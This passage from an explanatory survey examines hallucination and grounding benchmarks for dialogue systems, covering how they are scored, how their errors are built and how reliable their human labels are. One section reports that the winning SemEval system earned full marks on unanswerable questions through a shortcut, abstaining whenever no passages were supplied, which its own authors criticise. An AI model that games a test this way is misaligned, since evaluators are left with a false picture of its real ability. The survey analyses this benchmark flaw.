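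A system that gives a wrong date and later corrects it has contradicted itself, but the correction helps the user. VISTA's store can allow for this if the judge rejected the wrong date when it first appeared. A judge that reads the full history and looks only for conflicts might flag the correction.

### MTRAG and SemEval-2026 Task 8

Newer benchmarks use longer conversations and include questions that the source can't answer. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MTRAG. It covers four document collections and contains 110 human-created conversations, which average 7.7 turns. In each of its 842 tasks, a system must write the next reply in one of these conversations.

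SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, based Task 8 on MTRAG in 2026. In one track, the organisers gave each system the conversation and a set of reference passages, while in another, systems had to retrieve the passages themselves. Researchers can attribute an unsupported statement to the system that wrote the reply when the passages are given, but a bad answer may also result from a bad search when the system has to retrieve them.

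The rules for the given-passage track resemble those of AIS. A reply must rest strictly on the passages, and the earlier turns help clarify the question. If a user asks "How much does it cost?", the system needs the earlier turns to identify what "it" refers to, but must take the price from a passage.

The test had 507 tasks. The passages fully answered 285 of the questions (56.2%) and partly answered 47 (9.3%). Another 97 (19.1%) were unanswerable, so the system should have abstained. The remaining 78 (15.4%) were underspecified, meaning too vague to answer as written, so the system should usually have asked what the user meant.

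Each system received three scores: a combination of several automatic measures of textual similarity, including ROUGE; a judge model's rating of the reply's quality; and a measure of whether the passages supported the reply. A separate judge identified abstentions, and a system that correctly abstained on an unanswerable question received full marks on all three. Without this adjustment, a correct "I don't know" could score badly because it has little in common with a passage or a full answer.

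The official result was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which stays closer to the lowest score than an ordinary average does. The winning entry, by Bondarenko and colleagues, got about 0.64 for similarity, 0.84 for quality and 0.93 for support. Its result was therefore

3 / (1/0.64 + 1/0.84 + 1/0.93) ≈ 0.78.

The system's exact score was 0.7827, which placed it first among 26 teams. The strongest of the organisers' baselines scored 0.6390. This is a combined score, so it does not mean that 78% of the replies were supported. The system did best on support, and its similarity score lowered the combined score most.

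The winning system collected replies from seven language models, had GPT-4o mini rate how well the passages supported each one, and submitted the highest-rated reply. Its support score was 0.98 in the team's own tests, which also used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and 0.93 in the organisers' evaluation. Some drop is expected when the same model chooses the replies and grades them, because its mistakes affect both steps.

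### An easy way to recognise unanswerable questions

All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. A program could therefore get full marks on them by replying "I don't have an answer" whenever passages were missing. The winning system did this, and Bondarenko and colleagues themselves criticise the benchmark for allowing it. In practice, a search usually returns something even when nothing relevant exists, so the system has to detect that the passages don't contain the answer.

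The shortcut can have a large effect. As a rough illustration, suppose a system averages 0.70 on the other 410 tasks. Full marks on the unanswerable questions would raise its overall average to about 0.76, while zero marks would lower it to about 0.57. That gap is larger than the winner's lead over the baseline.

Bondarenko and colleagues reply that their system also beat its best single model on answerable questions alone, though only by 0.785 to 0.782. This supports their point that the system did not win purely through the shortcut, but it is weak evidence that combining seven models improved the answers.

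Underspecified questions were much harder. The winning system scored 0.367 on them, while GLM-4.6, one of the system's own models, scored 0.381 with example conversations in its prompt. The team suggests that the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. A passage can fully support an answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask. Choosing replies only by how well the source supports them can therefore make a system worse at conversation.

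Prompting GLM-4.6 with examples instead of more detailed instructions raised its score on these unanswerable questions by 3.7 percentage points but made little difference on answerable ones. The examples included one with no passages, which showed the model how to abstain.

MTRAG gives every system the same conversation up to the question, and each system writes only one reply. This makes the comparison fair, but a system's errors never enter the conversation history, so MTRAG can't measure how they would affect its later replies.

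### HalluHard's conversations and citations

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, lets each system continue its own conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research and medicine and 200 about coding. Another language model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The system's input at each turn is the whole conversation so far, including its own errors.

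Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, but the system receives no source to work from. The questions cover specialised knowledge to make the benchmark difficult. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

For law, research and medicine, the judge checks the answers in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
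2. The judge searches the web for evidence, up to five times for each claim, and stops when it has enough.
3. It opens the most useful pages, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists and whether the work supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

The paper describes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering knowledge that changes over time. The cited paper exists, but it stresses that the answers should not change. A judge that checked only the cited title and authors would accept the claim.

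Most older judges of this kind used short extracts from search results as evidence. Reading the pages themselves improved the verdicts somewhat. On more than 120 claims from ten research answers, the HalluHard judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether the cited work supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for an older method. Two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The sample is small and covers only research questions, so the judge's reliability for law and medicine is less certain.

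Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist. It reads the whole answer, because a function that seems invented may be defined elsewhere in it. The judge counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains one invented package or function.

The table shows the hallucination rates for two strong models, with and without web search.

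| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine two units, since the coding figures are shares of answers and the others are shares of claims. Search lowered hallucination rates most in research and medicine, but it slightly raised Opus 4.5's rate for coding and GPT-5.2's for law.

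Newer and larger models did better within the GPT and Claude families. GPT-5-nano had the highest average rate, 85.1%. Models released since these tests are considerably stronger, so the 30% figure shouldn't be taken as the current state of the art.

### What changes when a system finds its own sources

In FaithDial or the given-passage track of Task 8, every system has to use the same text. In HalluHard, the system chooses what to cite, and its choice affects its chance of making a mistake. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. Some of Claude's lead on research questions may therefore come from citing easier sources rather than from using sources more carefully.

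On research questions, search made false references rare for both models, but GPT-5.2 still often made claims that the cited work did not support. The share of claims with a false reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited work did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

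Without search, a model has to cite from memory, so the test mainly measures whether it can recall a work and its contents. Fan and colleagues consider this closer to a test of hallucination than giving the model a document, which they argue also measures how well the model follows the instruction to use nothing else. But following that instruction is much of what a grounded dialogue system has to do. A model with an excellent memory could still add true but unsupported facts to a reply about a company's documents.

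When systems choose their own sources, the results also depend on what the judge can read. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because the judge could not open the links it returned. The rate also covers only claims with citations, so an invented claim without one would go unchecked.

HalluHard's main results don't measure abstention separately. In an additional experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented works and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in a model's training data, which may lead the model to guess. The unanswerable questions in Task 8 may be easy for a similar reason, since a system with no passages has no related text to base a guess on.

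### Errors carried from one turn to the next

In HalluHard's law, research and medicine questions, hallucination rates generally rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Depending on the model and the subject, 3% to 20% of the false references in the first answer reappeared later. The judge checks each claim against the cited work and doesn't count earlier turns as evidence, so each repeat counts as a new hallucination.

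The repeated references show that errors carry over, but they may not explain the whole rise. At least 80% of the first answer's false references never reappeared. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since users tend to ask for details after a general answer. Tang and colleagues also found with CogniBench that later turns contain more inferences that go beyond the source, even when no one has introduced an error.

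In coding conversations, the models' hallucination rate fell in later turns, although their earlier mistakes remained in the context. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to a single function or problem, leaving less room for invention.

A more direct test would give a model the same follow-up question after two versions of the conversation, one with the false reference and one with a correct replacement. Any difference between the answers would come from the error. The fixed histories in MTRAG would suit this test because researchers could change one earlier statement and keep everything else the same.

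## How far constructed errors and human labels can be trusted

In several benchmarks, researchers create unsupported replies by changing statements, so they know where each error is. This costs less than labelling a system's natural output and lets them choose how many errors of each kind to include. But a detector may score well by recognising traces of the editing instead of checking the source. Human labels also contain mistakes, and both problems make a difference between two scores harder to interpret.

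### Inserted, prompted and simulated errors

Lewis and colleagues describe FADE as a benchmark that inserts factual errors, but they tested VISTA on FADE's "observed" part, which contains GPT-2's own replies with human-verified labels. A FADE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part a study used.

HaluEval (2023) prompts a language model to hallucinate. Its dialogue part has 10,000 hallucinated replies and 10,000 sound ones. Labels in both groups can be wrong, because the model may write a sound reply despite the instruction, and a supposedly sound reply may contain an unnoticed error. Lewis and colleagues left HaluEval out of their tests because its evidence was inconsistently formatted and its guidelines did not clearly separate opinions from facts.

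Researchers can also let two language models converse freely until they make errors. For *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of models a topic to discuss. People corrected turns that didn't sound like human language and had the models continue from there. Scholars then labelled the conversations. Nobody asked the models to hallucinate, so the errors are more natural than HaluEval's. But the questions still come from a model, and the corrections may have removed awkward turns that a real system would produce.

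*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines natural and prompted errors, using 18,357 turns from FaithDial. For the natural errors, five language models replied to every turn, and GPT-4 marked 21,706 of the 91,785 replies (24%) as hallucinated. For the prompted errors, GPT-4 wrote two deliberately hallucinated replies to each turn, while FaithDial supplied the non-hallucinated ones. Prompted errors make up 63% of the hallucinated replies in HalluDial.

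When GPT-4 labelled the natural replies in HalluDial, it had a sound reply to compare them with. The same version of GPT-4 was later tested as a detector on the benchmark and matched only 79.5% of the labels. HalluJudge, a smaller model trained on HalluDial, matched 86.5%. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign of good data, but HalluJudge may also have learned to reproduce GPT-4's labelling patterns, including its mistakes.

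### From simulated dialogue to altered reply

*K-FinHallu*, the benchmark of Korean conversations about finance, combines simulation with insertion and has people check the results. Its construction has seven steps:

1. The team takes passages from official financial documents, using an existing dataset that supplies questions, answers and the exact words that support each answer.
2. GPT-4o plays the user. It picks a question about the same document or a similar passage and rewrites it as a conversational turn, for example by replacing a name with a pronoun. From the fourth turn on, it may ask the assistant to confirm an earlier statement.
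3. A second copy of GPT-4o plays the assistant and answers from the correct passage.
4. A program attaches ten passages to each turn. They include the correct one if the question should be answerable. Otherwise, all ten cover similar subjects but lack the answer.
5. A judge model discards weak dialogues and keeps 74.3% of them. People review and correct the rest.
6. A language model chooses a suitable turn and makes a small change to the reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each produce a version.
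7. People review every altered turn and revise it where necessary.

The test set contains 404 altered dialogues and 404 faithful ones, derived from 202 originals. An altered reply may contradict the passages by confusing a credit loan with a mortgage loan, dropping the word "only" from a rule, or changing a rate. It may also add a short invented detail or answer a slightly different question from the one asked.

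The program can construct two kinds of error without writing a new claim. For a "false acceptance", it keeps a good reply but replaces the passages with ones that lack the answer. For a "false refusal", it keeps the passages but replaces the reply with a refusal. Most of the benchmarks discussed so far would not count a refusal as a hallucination, because it contains no unsupported content.

### Whether inserted errors resemble natural ones

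K-FinHallu compares these errors with natural ones from two sources. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote their own replies to the 404 faithful cases, and GPT-5-mini judged 282 of the 808 replies to be hallucinated. Experts also confirmed 224 hallucinations from a financial chatbot already in use. The table gives the share of each kind of error. Its first column comes from counts in the paper's detailed results.

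| Kind of error | Inserted (404) | Models' own replies (282) | Chatbot in use (224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 39.1% | 6.7% | 20.1% |
| Unverifiable detail | 19.3% | 4.6% | 36.6% |
| Irrelevant answer | 19.1% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| False refusal | 12.9% | 67.0% | 4.9% |
| False acceptance | 9.7% | 20.6% | 29.0% |

All five kinds occur naturally, but in very different proportions. Only 35 of the models' 808 replies (4.3%) contained a contradiction, an unverifiable detail or an irrelevant answer. The two natural samples also differ a lot from each other, mainly because GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times. No single mix would represent every system, and *K-FinHallu* describes its own mix as a controlled stress test. Its overall scores therefore can't predict how many errors a detector would catch in practice.

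How hard an inserted error is to detect also depends on the model that wrote it. GPT-5 recognised 82% of GPT-4o's irrelevant answers but only 41% of Gemini's. GPT-4o's answers tended to be off topic, while Gemini's used nearby facts from the same source. For example, one of Gemini's altered replies gave the date a new valuation rule took effect, although the question was when monitoring of the rule would begin.

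Averaged over the five kinds of error, GPT-5 caught 85% of the errors inserted by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o caught 84%. Of the errors inserted by Gemini, GPT-5 caught 70% and GPT-4o caught 80%. GPT-5 was the better detector overall because it raised far fewer false alarms. But a researcher who looked only at the share of errors caught could reach different conclusions about which detector was better, depending on which model inserted the errors.

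The most direct comparison of prompted and natural errors uses question answering rather than dialogue. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on HaluEval's question-answering part, RAGTruth, and TRIVIA+, their own set of 3,224 answers from three models. They trained a Mistral-7B detector separately for each dataset and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without further training.

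| Test data | Errors | Share hallucinated | Trained detector, accuracy | Judge model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prompted | 50% | 99.6% | 81.5% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 29% | 87.4% | 80.6% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 35% | 72.7% | 74.9% |

The trained detector beat the judge by 18 points on HaluEval and by 7 on RAGTruth, but lost by 2 on TRIVIA+. It probably learned to recognise the style of HaluEval's wrong answers, which a model had been instructed to write. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to check facts almost perfectly on one dataset and so much less well on another.

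HaluEval's sources are also much shorter, averaging 344 characters compared with 9,300 for TRIVIA+, but length explains only part of the gap. On TRIVIA+ sources under 1,000 characters, the trained detector's F1 was still only 0.725, compared with 0.996 on HaluEval. The selection of questions for TRIVIA+ also favoured those that one model seemed to answer badly, which may have made that set harder.

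HaluEval's dialogue part relies on the same kind of prompting, so very high scores from detectors trained on it deserve the same suspicion. Scores on K-FinHallu from detectors trained on its own data do too. Training Qwen3-8B on 2,624 dialogues made by the same procedure as the benchmark raised its accuracy in sorting replies into four classes from 68.8% to 89.6%, ahead of GPT-5's 85.5%. Testing this detector on the chatbot's natural errors would show how much of the gain carries over, but other researchers can't run that test because the conversations are private.

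### What agreement between annotators measures

Natural replies avoid traces of editing, but people have to find and label the errors. To support these labels, researchers usually report how much the annotators agree beyond chance.

| What people judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN: whole replies, three labels | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.7 |
| Q² set: whole replies, supported or not | Fleiss' kappa | 0.853 |
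| FaithDial: support categories | Fleiss' kappa | 0.75 |
| FaithDial: speech acts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 |
| VISTA: single claims, five labels | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.832 |
| K-FinHallu: whether an inserted error is of the intended kind | Gwet's AC1 | 0.82 |
| HalluDial: quality of detectors' explanations | Cohen's kappa | 0.902 |

The highest figure, 0.902, measures how closely three people agreed when rating how well detectors located and explained errors in HalluDial. It doesn't concern hallucination labels, so GPT-4's labels could be wrong even if the raters agreed perfectly.

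Gwet's AC1 differs from kappa in how it estimates chance agreement, and it stays high when one label is much more common than the other. In the earlier example where a very common label lowered kappa to 0.22, AC1 would be 0.83. The K-FinHallu team chose AC1 for this reason, and their AC1 of 0.82 isn't comparable with the kappas in the table.

Selecting only clear cases also raises agreement. Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of clear replies and 70% of borderline ones, and each marks half of the replies as unsupported. If half of the replies are borderline, the annotators agree on 82.5% overall and kappa is 0.65. Removing the borderline replies raises kappa to 0.90, even though the annotators are no better at the task.

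The Q² set probably benefited from this effect, because its annotators selected clear examples. *TRUE* also reports that only one of the paper's authors labelled each reply, so each final label rests on one person's reading. The 0.853 can therefore describe only replies that more than one of them judged.

BEGIN's lower figure comes from a more careful procedure. Dziri and colleagues trained the annotators on two batches of about 100 replies, corrected their misunderstandings, and used the majority label for each reply. They dropped replies that received three different labels, so some of the most disputed cases are missing. In a pilot, they had tried to separate hallucinations, contradictions and off-topic remarks, but the boundaries were too hard to apply.

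Agreement between annotators depends on what they are asked to judge. In FaithDial, they agreed more on whether a reply was supported than on its speech acts, meaning what the speaker was doing, such as giving an opinion or acknowledging a remark. For VISTA, agreement also depended on which claims people listed. Any two students shared, on average, 75% of their combined claims, although all the students had started from the same machine-written list.

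People can also agree on a wrong label. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training for TRIVIA+. Afterwards, a single annotator's label was right about 77% of the time, and a label two annotators agreed on was right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the 89% would have been at least 92%. The annotators seem to have made mistakes on the same cases, perhaps because the sources were long. The team collected up to six labels for some sentences to reduce such mistakes.

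### Audits of existing labels

*TRUE* checked the labels of 280 texts from its collection. Of the 80 texts that all three leading metrics had apparently misjudged, 35 (44%) had wrong labels. The labels were also wrong for 27 of the 100 texts that only one or two of the metrics had apparently misjudged, and for 10 of 100 texts chosen at random.

With samples of this size, the overall share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%. If it is 10%, a metric that judged every text correctly would score only 90%. Wrong labels are also most common in the cases that are hardest for metrics, which are the cases a developer would study to improve a good metric.

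Relabelling for VISTA changed far more. Lewis and colleagues compared the students' labels for 227 turns with the original labels from AIS, BEGIN, FADE and FaithDial.

| Original label | New label | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | 30 |
| Supported | Unsupported, because of an unsupported or contradicted fact | 34 |
| Supported | Unsupported, because of subjective or uncertain content | 18 |
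| Unsupported | Supported | 8 |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | 137 |

The new labels differ from the originals for 60 turns (26.4%), 52 of which changed from supported to unsupported. The students upheld 94% of the original "unsupported" labels but only 37% of the "supported" ones. Annotators who read a whole reply may miss one unsupported detail among several correct ones, whereas the students had to judge every claim separately.

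Eighteen of the changed turns contain subjective or uncertain content and may have been labelled correctly under the original rules, since researchers disagree about whether opinions need support. In the other 34 (15%), the original annotators apparently missed an unsupported fact. This share may not hold for the full benchmarks, because 40 of the 140 conversations were chosen as likely to contain abstentions or contradictions.

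On the new labels, GPT-5 with VISTA's procedure judged 92.5% of turns correctly. A program that called every turn unsupported would have scored 83.3%. GPT-5 made 17 mistakes, while that program would have made 38. Llama-70B scored 79.7%, worse than the program. The models also had an easier task than in normal use, since they worked from the students' final list of claims.

### Reference answers in the SemEval task

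When a benchmark compares replies with reference answers, mistakes in those answers also affect the scores. Bondarenko and colleagues, who won the SemEval task, used several language models to check its reference answers against the passages. They report a "notable fraction" of misleading or incorrect answers but give no rate. One answer mixed up how long two IBM services keep data.

They also argue that some reference answers are incomplete. The annotators found passages with search tools, which can miss evidence for broad questions such as how to open a small business. A system that gives a fuller answer may lose points for content the reference lacks. The systems and judges also had no shared rules on matters such as using outside knowledge, so a reply could follow one reasonable policy and lose points under another.

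Another criticism is that an automatic metric can correlate highly with human judgement across very unequal systems and still fail to rank the best few correctly. Suppose people give three good systems 80, 82 and 84 points, and a metric gives them 84, 82 and 80. The metric ranks them in reverse order, and the correlation is −1. Adding one poor system that gets 20 from both raises the correlation to 0.99.

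### How large a difference to believe

Chance can produce sizeable gaps in small test sets. On 500 replies from AIS, VISTA with Mistral-7B scored 6.0 points higher than FActScore, but the two methods gave different verdicts on 312 replies, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, VISTA led by 6.2 points and the verdicts differed on only 169 replies, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

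A larger test set reduces this problem but doesn't correct wrong labels. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a metric with true accuracy *a* will score 0.1 + 0.8*a*. Metrics that are truly 90% and 80% accurate will score 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better metric still scores higher.

Real labelling mistakes are not random, however, and they can change how metrics rank. Suppose two metrics disagree on 100 of 1,000 replies, and the labels favour metric A on 60 of them and metric B on 40, so A leads by 2 points. Suppose also that 27 of those 100 labels are wrong, as in *TRUE*'s sample of cases where some metrics failed. If 21 of the wrong labels favour A and 6 favour B, correcting them puts B ahead by 1 point.

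Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues observed a similar reversal when they replaced about 15% of TRIVIA+'s test labels with those of dissenting annotators. With the original labels, a version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from a model for consistency, scored 75.7%, ahead of the Claude judge's 74.9%. With the altered labels, it scored 71.0% and fell behind the judge's 72.4%.

Labels from a judge model caused much larger distortions. About a quarter of these labels were wrong, and they tended to be wrong in cases that other judge models also got wrong. A Claude judge with a few examples in its prompt was 73.8% accurate against the human labels but 93.0% accurate against the judge model's labels, and its lead over the trained detector grew from 1.1 points to 24.5. HalluDial's labels come from GPT-4, so even a large lead on that benchmark may likewise partly reflect similarity to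 GPT-4.

As a rough guide, a lead of two or three points is too small to show which metric is better, even on a large test set. A lead of about five points deserves attention if the test set has thousands of human-labeled replies. A lead of ten or more is probably real, provided that neither metric was trained on errors made by the same procedure as those in the test set. Comparing scores across benchmarks with different rules requires a wider margin, because a change in how to treat subjective and uncertain content was enough to change 8% of the labels in VISTA's sample.

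Researchers can often settle a smaller difference between two metrics' scores without relabelling a whole benchmark. When both metrics give the same verdict on a reply, correcting its label changes their scores equally, so only the replies on which they disagree need to be rechecked. For VISTA and FActScore with GPT-4o, that would mean 169 replies instead of 500.
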